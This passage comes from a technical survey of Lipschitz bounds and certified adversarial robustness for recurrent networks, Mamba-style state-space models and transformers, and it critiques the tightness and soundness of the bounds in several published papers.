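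The change of $h_t$ is at most the bound on the change of $c_t$ plus $\tfrac14\|U_o\|_\infty\|\Delta h_{t-1}\|$. Given the bound on the cell state, the condition on $U_f$ implies $\|c_{t-1}\|\|U_f\|_\infty<1-F$. The coefficients of $\|\Delta h_{t-1}\|$ then sum to less than $1-F$, and adding the coefficient $F$ of $\|\Delta c_{t-1}\|$ gives a total below 1. In the Euclidean norm, the proof guarantees contraction only over a number of steps that grows like $\log d$, where $d$ is the width of the state.

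These conditions are restrictive. Without biases, $a$ is never negative, so $F$ is at least 1/2. Even in the best case, $F = 1/2$, the row sums must be below 1/2 for two of the matrices, below 1/4 for $U_f$, and at most 1/8 for $U_z$.

Miller and Hardt measured how much the constraint worsens performance by retraining their best unconstrained models with it, without retuning other settings. Plain networks had to satisfy $\|U\|_2<1$, and LSTMs had to satisfy the conditions above. Lower scores are better on every task except slot filling, which means labeling the words of a travel query.

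| Task | Plain, free | Plain, contracting | LSTM, free | LSTM, contracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music (negative log-likelihood) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Slot filling (F1 score) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Words (perplexity) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Characters (bits per character) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The constraint barely affected the performance of plain networks, but it removed the LSTM's entire advantage in character-level language modeling and much of its advantage at the word level. Miller and Hardt suspect that their conditions are stricter than necessary. Using only inputs from the data, they searched by gradient ascent for pairs of states that don't move closer together in the unconstrained language models. The character model contracted over about 80 steps and the word model over about 100. This is evidence about typical text, but it doesn't provide a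 bound because the search can miss the worst pair.

### Recurrences with a skip term

Some recurrent networks add a small update to the old state, $h_t=h_{t-1}+s\,f(h_{t-1},x_t)$, where $s$ is a step size. If $f$ has bound $L$ in the state, the $1+L$ rule for residual blocks gives a factor of $1+sL$ per step and

$$(1+sL)^T\le e^{sLT}$$

for the effect of the initial state. With a fixed step size this grows exponentially, although slowly at first. For $sL=0.01$ it is 2.7 after 100 steps and about 2,400 after 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image.

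The factor $1+sL$ is never below 1, so this rule can't show that a network forgets. For that, the update needs a term that pulls the state back. Erichson, Azencot and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks*, add a linear one:

$$h_t=h_{t-1}+s\big(Ah_{t-1}+\tanh(Uh_{t-1}+Wx_t+b)\big).$$

They analyse the continuous-time version, in which $s$ tends to zero. Suppose all eigenvalues of the symmetric part $\tfrac12(A+A^\top)$ are at most $-a$, with $a>0$. When two states receive the same input, the linear term shrinks the distance between them at a rate of at least $a$, and the tanh term can stretch it at a rate of at most $\|U\|_2$. The distance therefore decays exponentially if $a>\|U\|_2$. Their stability theorem assumes either this condition or another, which requires $A$ and $U$ to be suitably aligned.

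In discrete time the step size matters too. One step has the bound

$$\sqrt{1-2sa+s^2\|A\|_2^2}+s\,\|U\|_2 .$$

With $a=1$, $\|U\|_2=0.5$ and $\|A\|_2=3$, the bound is 0.993 for $s=0.1$ but 1.25 for $s=0.3$. For some $A$ of this norm, even the linear part expands at the larger step, so contraction in continuous time does not guarantee contraction in the discrete-time network.

Erichson and colleagues build both $A$ and $U$ from a symmetric part, a skew-symmetric part (which only rotates the state) and a small multiple of the identity. They keep the decay weak to preserve memory, but this makes any length-independent bound large. They guarantee that the relevant eigenvalues change slowly when the skew-symmetric part dominates, but not that training stays inside the stable region. "Lipschitz" in the network's name refers to the tanh term, not to a certified constant.

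When reading MNIST images pixel by pixel, the unit reached 99.4% accuracy, compared with 97.3% for an LSTM baseline. With the pixels in a fixed random order, it reached 96.3%, compared with 92.7% for the LSTM. When it read eight pixels at a time, which makes the sequences shorter, its accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack was 93.0%, compared with 88.5% and 84.7% for two other recurrent networks based on differential equations. The robustness figures come from particular attacks, so stronger ones might lower them.

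### Convex relaxation of the unrolled network

The weighted norm in the earlier example was chosen by inspection. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) uses a semidefinite program to find the weights. Its method, RNN-SDP, adapts LipSDP to the unrolled network and treats the initial state as an additional input.

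The program encodes the weight matrices exactly but keeps only the slope limits of the activations. If the argument of a tanh unit changes by $\Delta v$ and its output by $\Delta\varphi$, slopes between 0 and 1 imply $\Delta\varphi\,(\Delta v-\Delta\varphi)\ge0$. The program then looks for the smallest $L$ for which some multipliers $\tau_i\ge0$, one per unit and time step, satisfy

$$L^2\|\Delta_{\text{in}}\|^2-\|\Delta_{\text{out}}\|^2\ \ge\ \sum_i\tau_i\,\Delta\varphi_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta\varphi_i)$$

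for all vectors of changes, including ones the network can't produce. For changes it can produce, the right-hand side is non-negative, so $L$ is a Lipschitz bound.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested this on 100 small tanh networks that predict the water levels in three simulated connected tanks. They trained every network until $\|U\|_2<1$. For sequences of length 1, the average bound was less than 1% above the steepest slope a gradient search found. For longer sequences of up to 100 steps, the gap settled at about 30%. Random sampling with 10 million pairs of inputs found much smaller slopes than the gradient search, particularly for long sequences, so it is a poor way to judge how tight a bound is. Using the known input range of −1 to 1 lowered the bounds by only 1.1% on average.

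They don't compare the method with the product of norms or the geometric sums. The method's bound is never worse than the Frobenius sum, extended to include the initial state, because giving all units at one time step the same multiplier reproduces that sum. How much better it is depends on the weights. In the two-entry example above, separate multipliers for the two entries reduce a bound of at least $10^{32}$ to 26 or less.

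Computation time rises quickly with $T$. For inputs of width $m$ and a state of width $d$, the program uses a square matrix of side $mT+d(T+1)$. With $m=3$, $d=64$ and $T=100$, the side is 6,764. When the side doubles, a standard solver that ignores the matrix's zero entries takes at least eight times as long per iteration. One run bounds only the last output, so bounding every output up to step $T$ takes $T$ runs. Hamelbeck and Schiffer report no running times.

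They prefer one run per output because they think measuring the whole output sequence at once can understate the sensitivity. However, the Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio over all input changes, so it is never smaller for the whole sequence than for a single output. In their example, two inputs change by 4 and 3, and the outputs by 5 and 0. Both changes have Euclidean norm 5, so the ratio is 1, although the first output changed 1.25 times as much as the only input it depends on. Changing only the first input gives a ratio of at least 1.25 for the whole sequence.

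### State-space layers with fixed transitions

A state-space layer has a linear recurrence and applies the activation only to the output. *LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) constructs the matrices of such layers so that the whole stack satisfies a chosen Lipschitz bound for any values of the trained parameters. As in the semidefinite methods for pooling, each layer passes a weighted norm to the next, so the bound is not a product of separate layer constants.

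Yoshino and colleagues first set the bound to 1 and searched over both inputs and parameters for the steepest slope. They found slopes between 0.996 and 1 for networks with one to eight layers, so some networks of this form nearly reach the bound. Trained networks can stay well below it. The group trained two-layer models with a bound of 10 to imitate the system $x_t=\alpha x_{t-1}+u_t$ with output $\tanh(x_t)$. Summing the geometric series shows that this system has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 1.1, 2 and 10 for $\alpha=0.1$, 0.5 and 0.9. The largest slopes measured in the trained models were 1.1, 1.9 and 6.0, while the certificate would use 10 in all three cases.

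The models imitated the system far more accurately than LipKernel, a convolutional design with the same kind of guarantee. At $\alpha=0.9$, their normalized squared error was 0.003, compared with 0.43 for the best LipKernel model. They were roughly ten times slower than LipKernel to train and run.

### Transitions that depend on the input

In Mamba, a sequence model, how much of the old state is kept depends on the input, so the matrix applied to the state can change at each step. Cao, Liu and colleagues point out in *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* (2026) that switching between matrices can produce unbounded states even if each matrix is stable by itself. For instance, the powers of the matrix $U$ from the earlier example and of its transpose both tend to zero, but applying the two matrices alternately stretches some vector by a factor of about 4.5 per pair.

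Mamba avoids this problem because its transition matrices are diagonal with entries between 0 and 1. Each entry of the state then follows its own recurrence,

$$h_t=a_th_{t-1}+(1-a_t)c_t,\qquad a_t=e^{-r\Delta_t},$$

where $r>0$ is a trained rate, and the network computes the timescale $\Delta_t>0$ and the target $c_t$ from the input. (The released code uses a slightly different input term.) The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the target, so if all targets and the initial state lie between $-B$ and $B$, every later state does too.

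A bound on the state does not give a Lipschitz bound, because changing the input also changes $a_t$. In *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) prove that the recurrence is stable, but they hold the input-dependent parameters fixed. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) outlines a bound for the full network as a product of local Lipschitz constants. The constants are local because functions such as $e^x$ are Lipschitz only on bounded sets.

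Let a tilde mark the run with the changed input. The difference $e_t=h_t-\tilde h_t$ satisfies

$$e_t=a_te_{t-1}+(1-a_t)(c_t-\tilde c_t)+(a_t-\tilde a_t)(\tilde h_{t-1}-\tilde c_t).$$

The last term is the difficult one. Cao and colleagues bound $|a_t-\tilde a_t|$ by a multiple of $|\Delta_t-\tilde\Delta_t|$, so each step can add the same amount to the difference. If the timescales are tiny, $a_t$ is close to 1 and earlier contributions barely fade, so the bound grows linearly with the sequence length. It levels off only if the timescales have a positive lower bound.

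Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, compare the timescales by their ratio instead. If they differ by at most a factor of $e^\rho$ at each step, then

$$|a_t-\tilde a_t|\le(e^\rho-1)(1-a_t).$$

A step that hardly fades the old difference now hardly adds to it either. If the targets differ by at most $\eta$, the inequality for $|e_t|$ is again a weighted average, this time of $|e_{t-1}|$ and a fixed number. Two runs from the same initial state therefore never differ by more than

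$$\eta+2B(e^\rho-1),$$

at any length and without a lower limit on the timescale. Mamba's timescale is a softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, and its logarithm never changes by more than $z$ does. So a Lipschitz bound for $z$ gives $\rho$ directly.

For $B=1$, $\eta=0$ and $\rho=0.1$, the bound is 0.21. Humphries and Midgley construct runs whose difference comes arbitrarily close to $\eta+2B\tanh(\rho/2)$, which is 0.10 here, so for small changes the bound is at most about twice the best possible. For the input term in the released code, they need an upper limit on the timescale and get larger constants. The proof doesn't cover Mamba-3, whose transitions are complex numbers.

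The bound was tested on whole Mamba blocks in small two-block models trained on one day of trading data for a stock index fund. With a softplus timescale, the only lower limit on the timescale that could be certified was about $10^{-21}$, far too small to stop the older kind of bound from growing linearly. At 5,000 steps, the older bound was about 20,000 times larger than the new one. In a model that keeps the timescale between 0.001 and 0.1, the older bound was tighter for at most the first 8 steps and about 540 times larger at 5,000 steps.

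The new block bounds were still between 6 and 19 million, measured by the largest entry of the change. Gradient attacks found slopes 300,000 to 3 million times smaller. When Humphries and Midgley followed random input changes through each block, the gap between the bound and the observed change widened by a factor of 18 to 39 at the recurrence and 98 to 147 at the output gate and projection, so the recurrence is not the main cause. The bounds are too large mostly because they allow every intermediate quantity to take its worst value at the same time. Bounds on the effect of small changes around a known input were at most 12.7 times what the attacks found.

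## The bound for a whole transformer and what it certifies

A transformer layer contains two residual blocks, one around attention and one around a feed-forward network, each with its own normalization. Combining the rules for these parts gives a Lipschitz bound for one layer, and multiplying the bounds for all layers gives a Lipschitz bound for the whole model.

### One layer, then twelve

Let $L_N$, $L_A$ and $L_F$ be Lipschitz bounds for the normalization, the attention and the feed-forward network. A pre-norm block computes $x+f(N(x))$, so the composition and addition rules give the layer the bound

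$$(1+L_NL_A)(1+L_NL_F).$$

A post-norm block computes $N(x+f(x))$, and the layer has the bound

$$L_N^2\,(1+L_A)(1+L_F).$$

Emadi proves both in the worst-token norm. The attention bound requires the tokens to be bounded. In a pre-norm layer, the normalization just before the attention bounds them. In a post-norm layer, the last normalization of the previous layer bounds them, so the first layer needs a separate limit on the size of the model's input.

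With $\epsilon=0.00001$ and $\gamma=1$, $L_N$ is about 316. If $L_A=L_F=1$, a pre-norm layer has a bound of about 100,000, and twelve layers have a bound of about $10^{60}$. For post-norm, the bounds are about 400,000 and $10^{67}$. They are this large because of the normalization. With $L_N=1$, twelve layers of either kind would have a bound of $4^{12}$, or about 17 million. If $L_N$ stayed at 316 and $L_A$ and $L_F$ were cut to 0.1, twelve pre-norm layers would still have a bound of about $10^{36}$.

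The value $L_A=1$ is optimistic, too. Emadi's bound for attention adds up the heads, and for width 768, 12 heads and weight norms of 1 it gives

$$12\,\Big(1+\frac{2\times768}{\sqrt{64}}\Big)=2{,}316 .$$

This raises the twelve-layer pre-norm bound to about $10^{100}$.

A slope of $10^{60}$ could only hold over an extremely small distance. If we measure tokens by their root mean square (RMS), a normalized token has size at most 1, so two normalized tokens differ by at most 2. With $L_A=L_F=1$, each of the 24 blocks then adds at most 2 to the distance between two runs of the model. Runs whose inputs differ by $\delta$ end up at most $\delta+48$ apart, which is tighter than the Lipschitz bound unless $\delta$ is below about $5\times10^{-59}$.

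For ordinary tokens the local constants are much smaller. Suppose every token has standard deviation 1 at every normalization, so that $L_N\approx1$ near the given input, and the scores are computed from one token by a map with Lipschitz constant 1. The bound is then about 17 million, and a margin of 3 gives a certified radius of about $10^{-7}$, which is still too small to be useful in practice. A change of this size can grow to a length of about 1 by the last normalization, but at width 768 that hardly affects the normalization's local constant, so the assumption $L_N\approx1$ remains valid.

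The layer bounds also don't predict which design trains better. In Emadi's short training runs, with three random seeds per design, all three pre-norm runs reached a loss of about 4.51. One post-norm run reached 4.98, and the other two got stuck near 7.67. In the stuck runs, the gradients in the first 34 of 36 layers had vanished (at most $7\times10^{-6}$), even though post-norm has the larger upper bound.

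Emadi points out that pre-norm and post-norm networks have different Jacobians. If the blocks of a pre-norm network have branch Jacobians $J_k$, the whole network's Jacobian is the product of the factors $I+J_k$, which expands to $I+\sum_kJ_k$ plus higher-order terms and so contains an identity term at any depth. In a post-norm network, a normalization Jacobian multiplies every factor, so the expansion has no separate identity term. The identity term doesn't guarantee large gradients in a pre-norm network, because other terms can cancel it. In Emadi's example, the blocks alternately compute $x+ax$ and $x-ax$. For $a=0.5$ and 24 blocks, the network multiplies its input by $0.75^{12}\approx0.03$, while the product bound is $1.5^{24}\approx16{,}800$.

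### Bounding the activations, then the slopes

Newhouse and colleagues removed the normalization layers and controlled the weights instead. Without normalization, nothing resets the size of the tokens, and the attention bound depends on that size, so their algorithm goes through the network twice.

The bound measures a sequence by the largest RMS size of its tokens, and scales matrix norms to match, so that a matrix of norm 1 never increases a token's RMS size. Each residual block is a weighted average with weight $1/M$ on the branch. Attention divides its scores by the head width and its output by 3, and the activation is GELU divided by its largest slope, 1.1289.

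1. *Activations.* Start with embeddings of size at most $a=1$. After each block, replace $a$ with $(1-\frac1M)a+\frac1M\,g\,a$. For attention, $g=\|W_V\|\|W_O\|$, because an average of values is no larger than the largest value. For the feed-forward network, $g=\|W_{\text{in}}\|\|W_{\text{out}}\|/1.1289$.
2. *Slopes.* Start with $L=1$. After each block, replace $L$ with $(1-\frac1M)L+\frac1M\,L_{\text{block}}L$. For attention, $L_{\text{block}}$ follows from the weight norms and from the sizes of the queries, keys and values, which the first pass has bounded.

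If every matrix has norm 1, then $a$ and $L$ stay at 1 at any depth. If every matrix has norm $w$ and $wa\ge1$, an attention block has

$$L_{\text{block}}=w^4a^2 .$$

With $w=2$ and $M=24$ (12 attention and 12 feed-forward blocks), the limit on activations grows to about 14 and the Lipschitz bound to about 2 trillion. The feed-forward blocks contribute only a factor of 4. Attention contributes the rest, because its factor grows with $a^2$, and $a$ grows exponentially with depth. The number of digits in the bound therefore grows roughly with the square of the depth, rather than in proportion to depth as it would if each block contributed a fixed factor.

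The published formulas contain two slips. The feed-forward bound in the second pass divides the weight norms by 1.1289. This is correct for bounding the size of activations, since GELU never increases the absolute value of a number, but not for bounding slopes, since the rescaled GELU has slope 1 at its steepest point. For 24 blocks with norm 1, the division makes the total about 6% too small. The second slip is in the formula for other attention scales, which contains $\sqrt{sd}$ where the derivation gives $sd$, with $s$ the factor on the scores and $d$ the head width. The two expressions agree for $s=1/d$. Newhouse and colleagues list this setting for their larger models but also mention sweeping over the attention scale, so it is unclear whether this slip affects any reported bound.

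### Keeping the norms small during training

A bound chosen before training requires a limit on every weight matrix after every update. Newhouse and colleagues used Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known spectral norm, at most the learning rate $\eta$. This turns ordinary weight decay into a strict limit. If each step shrinks a matrix by the factor $1-\lambda\eta$ and then adds an update of norm at most $\eta$, a norm of $1/\lambda$ can't grow any further, because

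$$\frac1\lambda(1-\lambda\eta)+\eta=\frac1\lambda .$$

They compared this with spectral normalization, which scales the whole matrix down, and with methods that lower only the singular values above a cap. Their "soft cap" applies $x-cx^3$ and then $x+cx^3$ to all singular values at once, with $c$ just large enough to cancel the growth from the update. In about 1,600 small image classifiers and 800 small transformers, Muon reached lower losses than AdamW, the more common optimizer, at the same Lipschitz bound.

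Spectral normalization used only two iterations, and the norms exceeded the cap by about 10%. If every matrix exceeds its cap by 10%, the bound that the two-pass algorithm computes for 24 blocks rises by about half when the cap is 1, but by more than 20 orders of magnitude when the cap is 16. A certificate therefore has to be computed from the final norms rather than the caps.

### Language models with an enforced bound

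The first test used a three-layer transformer that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's works. It reached 60% accuracy and a validation loss of 1.29 with a Lipschitz bound below 2. A public baseline with six layers had a loss of 1.47, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that it may not be well tuned. The best loss in their sweep was 1.20, at a bound of 6.02. The model with a bound below 2 needed a cap of about 2 on the matrix norms. If every matrix had reached that cap, the two-pass algorithm would give a bound of several thousand, so most of the matrices must have stayed well below the cap.

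The larger test used a model with 145 million parameters, trained on web text. The baseline came from a public competition to train a model of this kind to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. Every model in the table was trained on 0.7 billion tokens, except the one with cap 16, which was trained on 2.8 billion. The last column gives the largest entry of any activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens.

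| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| Cap 16, spectral normalization | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |
| Cap 8, soft cap | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Cap 8, spectral normalization | $10^{134}$ | 36.2% | 3.582 | 103 |
| Cap 8, hard cap | $10^{105}$ | 34.8% | 3.810 | 71 |
| LipsFormer | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |
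| Cap 1, spectral normalization | 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| No cap | none | training failed | – | – |

The capped models trained without layer normalization, query-key normalization or the tanh that the baseline uses to limit its final scores. The same architecture diverged without a cap. So weight caps can replace normalization in keeping training stable, at least at this size. But the capped model needed four times as much text to match the baseline.

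The model with bound 10 has a loss of 5.047, equivalent to assigning equal probability to about 156 tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. The bound of 10 comes mainly from a factor of 8 that multiplies the final scores.

Even this bound certifies little, because the factors of $\sqrt d$ in the RMS norm don't cancel when the width changes. If the last layer maps a width of 768 to 50,000 scores, a bound of 10 in the RMS norm becomes $10\sqrt{50{,}000/768}\approx81$ in Euclidean length. A margin of 3 then gives a radius of 0.026, which is about 0.1% of the length of an embedding with RMS size 1 and much less than the distance the embedding moves when a word is replaced.

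### LipsFormer as a whole model

Besides centering and cosine attention, LipsFormer uses residual connections that multiply each branch by a trained strength. Its Lipschitz bound is the product of $1+\alpha_i L_i$ over all blocks, where $\alpha_i$ is the strength in block $i$ and $L_i$ is the branch's bound. LipsFormer limits the weight norms only at the start of training, so the final bound can't be known in advance. The official code also sets $\epsilon=0$ in the cosine attention, which leaves the network without a finite bound.

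Newhouse and colleagues rebuilt LipsFormer as a language model with $\epsilon=10^{-6}$. It reached 30.1% accuracy when trained with Muon and 22.7% with AdamW, the optimizer used for the original LipsFormer.

Their figure of $10^{130}$ is not reliable. They applied the published attention bound, which grows with the square of the sequence length, but used the head width, 128, in place of the sequence length. For sequences longer than 128 tokens, the formula would give an even larger figure. But the formula itself is very loose. With weight norms of 1 and 1,024 tokens, it gives about 25 billion per head, compared with about 430,000 from the three-part argument for cosine attention. Over 12 layers, the gap grows to about 57 orders of magnitude.

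### What the small activations show

The largest activation in the model with bound $10^{264}$ was 160, about a thousand times smaller than in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case and that the bound may be loose.

It does show that the first pass is far too pessimistic for this batch. With every norm at 16, that pass allows activations of about $10^{25}$. But even if we could prove that no activation exceeds 160, an attention block would have $L_{\text{block}}\le16^4\times160^2\approx1.7$ billion, and the second pass would still give about $10^{107}$ for the network. The first pass's activation limits therefore account for less than two thirds of the digits in the network's bound.

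Small activations also don't imply small slopes. The function $\sin(1000x)$ stays between −1 and 1 but has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, and attention's output can jump between two moderate values when a token's vector barely changes. Testing on a batch of ordinary text also doesn't show how the model behaves on unusual inputs. A gradient search for the steepest slope would be a better test of how loose the bound is, but Newhouse and colleagues don't report one for their transformers.

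### Certified image classifiers

For image classifiers, the usual measure is again the percentage of images classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 36/255. Hu and colleagues tried to make transformers match LiResNet, their convolutional network with linear residual blocks. They removed layer normalization and replaced attention with either a version designed to have Lipschitz constant 1 or a "spatial MLP", which mixes image positions using fixed trained weights. In some networks they also made the residual branch of the feed-forward block linear. The table compares these networks with a LiResNet of the same width and depth.

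| Mixing between positions | Feed-forward block | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention with constant 1 | standard | 56.6 | 28.4 |
| Fixed weights | standard | 62.6 | 33.7 |
| Fixed weights | linear | 63.3 | 36.5 |
| Convolution (LiResNet) | – | 66.3 | 37.8 |

(Their own table lists 66.9 and 38.3 for LiResNet, but these figures belong to a network twice as wide.)

Results were about 5 to 6 points lower when attention weights depended on the image than when they were fixed. Hu and colleagues also mention L2 attention and conclude that none of the Lipschitz versions of attention was competitive. They suspect that the bounds for these layers are loose, whereas the norm of a convolution can be computed almost exactly. Attention with constant 1 may instead be less useful than ordinary attention, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

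*LipShiFT* replaces attention with shifts and normalization with centering. It also uses linear residual blocks and an activation that sorts pairs of entries and so preserves distances. Its comparison includes CertViT, a 2023 method by Gupta and Verma that shrinks the weights of pretrained vision transformers with L2 attention. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy at radius 36/255.

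| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | 75.1 / 33.1 | 46.2 / 9.1 | 36.3 / 2.3 |
| *LipShiFT* | 71.8 / 63.2 | 43.3 / 34.1 | 36.2 / 28.1 |
| *LipShiFT*, generated images | 73.6 / 65.2 | 44.5 / 35.8 | – |
| LiResNet, generated images | 82.1 / 70.1 | 55.5 / 41.5 | 46.7 / 33.6 |
| Improved LiResNet (2024), generated images | 87.0 / 78.1 | 62.1 / 50.1 | 48.4 / 37.0 |

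CertViT has almost the same ordinary accuracy as *LipShiFT* but certifies far fewer images. The Lipschitz bounds of the *LipShiFT* models range from 27 to 427. The CIFAR-10 model trained with generated images has the largest bound but also certifies the most images. This is possible because the certified radius depends on the margin as well as the bound.

The *LipShiFT* certificates have a soundness problem. *LipShiFT* trains with dropout, which sets a random fraction $p$ of the activations to zero, and multiplies the model's Lipschitz bound by $1-p$ at inference. This makes the bound too small, because the paper uses PyTorch, where dropout leaves activations unchanged at inference. The factor would be correct for the original form of dropout, which scales activations by $1-p$ at inference. With $p=0.5$, every certified radius would be twice as large as the unscaled bound justifies. The paper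 reports the highest certified accuracy at the highest dropout rate, 0.6, and attributes this to the rescaling.

Overall accuracy under attack gives no evidence of false certificates. On CIFAR-10, the model trained without generated images classified 65.0% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, more than the 63.2% certified at the same radius. But a failed attack doesn't prove that every attack would fail, and the two figures are close enough that a corrected bound would probably certify noticeably fewer images.

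Other certificates in this field also depend on details of the code. Brau and colleagues report that a formal check of GloRo, the certification framework behind LiResNet, found exploitable errors in its reference implementation. One demonstration model had certificates for 98.42% of the MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than that percentage allows.

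### Results from 2026

In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no transformer had been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They consider Lipschitz transformers more suitable for stabilizing training than for certification. *LipShiFT* uses the same radius as the convolutional networks and comes within a few points of some of them, but it has no attention. For networks with attention, the results for CertViT and for attention with constant 1 agree with their judgement.

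The strongest new result also comes from a network that uses shifts instead of attention. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 points at radius 1. Accuracy kept rising as the networks grew, whereas earlier designs had stopped improving.

They also prove that if a convolution acts on each channel separately and wraps around at the image border, it preserves all distances only if its filter has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible sign change. The idea is easy to see in one dimension on a long enough signal. A distance-preserving convolution must send perpendicular inputs to perpendicular outputs, so copies of the filter at different positions must be perpendicular. If the filter has two or more nonzero entries, one copy can be shifted until its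 last nonzero entry lines up with the first nonzero entry of another. The nonzero entries then overlap only there, so the inner product of the two copies isn't zero.

Some methods certify transformers without bounding attention at all. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times and takes a majority vote. If the top class wins with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, the certified radius is

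$$\frac\sigma2\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Psi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$ this is 0.64. As Brau and colleagues explain, the noise itself makes the transformed class probabilities Lipschitz with constant $1/\sigma$, whatever the network does.

*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) adds the noise inside the network, so only the layers before the noise need a sensitivity bound. With noise after the patch embedding, the linear layer that turns image patches into tokens, the certificates behaved as the theory predicts. With noise after an attention block, accuracy stayed at the baseline for every noise level, and the noise provided no certified robustness. The network had learned during training to compensate for the noise, presumably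 by making the signal larger than the noise, which no finite bound prevented.

### Which functions a Lipschitz transformer can represent

If small bounds reduce accuracy, one possible reason is that the constrained architecture can't represent the functions it needs. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* proves a result that counts against this explanation for transformers made of gradient-step layers. The result concerns real-valued functions of a query token and a context, which is a probability distribution over tokens. The functions must have Lipschitz constant 1 in the query and some constant $C$ in the context. The paper measures distance between contexts by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance the tokens must move to turn one context into the other.

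The theorem states that, on any closed and bounded set of tokens, these transformers can approximate every such function as closely as desired, for contexts of any length. The proof adapts a lemma by Anil and colleagues. Suppose a family of functions with a given Lipschitz constant contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. Suppose also that, for any two points and any pair of values the Lipschitz condition allows at those points, the family contains a function that takes those values. Then the family can approximate every function with that Lipschitz constant.

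The theorem covers only a single output, while a classifier has one score per class. Brau and colleagues describe the case of several outputs as open even for simpler Lipschitz networks. The architecture alone doesn't enforce the constants, because the input and output maps may have any norm. The theorem states only that suitable approximations exist among the networks that satisfy the constraint.

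The result uses a distance between contexts under which moving one of $n$ tokens by $\delta$ changes the context by only $\delta/n$. A function that copies one particular token out of 1,000 therefore needs $C\ge1{,}000$, and no fixed $C$ is enough for contexts of every length. The result fits functions that average over the context better than functions that look up a single item.

### Loose bounds or lost capability

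The model with bound $10^{264}$ is accurate, unlike the model with bound 10. The bounds may be loose, in which case accurate transformers could have moderate Lipschitz constants that the available methods can't prove. Alternatively, accurate transformers may be very sensitive, and limiting their sensitivity may make them less capable.

Several results suggest that the bounds are loose. Among the models with cap 8, the one with bound $10^{110}$ has a lower loss than the one with $10^{134}$, so loss doesn't simply fall as the bound grows. In small image classifiers without attention, Newhouse and colleagues obtained the same accuracy of about 45% with bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. The network with the smaller bound also kept its accuracy longer under attack.

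For text, a small Lipschitz constant is no obstacle in principle. Suppose the embeddings of any two different tokens are at least 1 apart, and every score lies between −15 and 15. Two different texts of the same length then have a worst-token distance of at least 1, and each score differs by at most 30, so on actual texts each score $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K=30$. A theorem of McShane extends such a function to all other inputs without increasing the constant, by the formula

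$$\min_y\big(f(y)+K\|x-y\|\big),$$

where $y$ runs over all texts of that length. So for any language model with scores in this range, there is a function with constant 30 per score that gives the same predictions on every text. For images the situation is similar. Hu and colleagues cite a 2020 finding that the classes in many standard datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both fully accurate and robust.

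These functions exist, but a network of reasonable size may be unable to compute them, and training may not find them. Evaluating the formula above requires a search through every possible text. Hu and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which fitting data smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting it. The 21.2% accuracy is therefore a real loss for this architecture at this size, whatever the reason.

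The two readings are also compatible. To guarantee a bound of 10, Newhouse and colleagues had to hold every matrix near norm 1, which rules out many networks whose true constant is below 10 but whose layer bounds multiply to far more. A loose bound then causes the loss of capability, because training has to limit the bound rather than the true constant. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the linear feed-forward block gained 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on CIFAR-100. This is consistent with the explanation, since the block's main effect on the certificate is a tighter bound for the same kind of layer.
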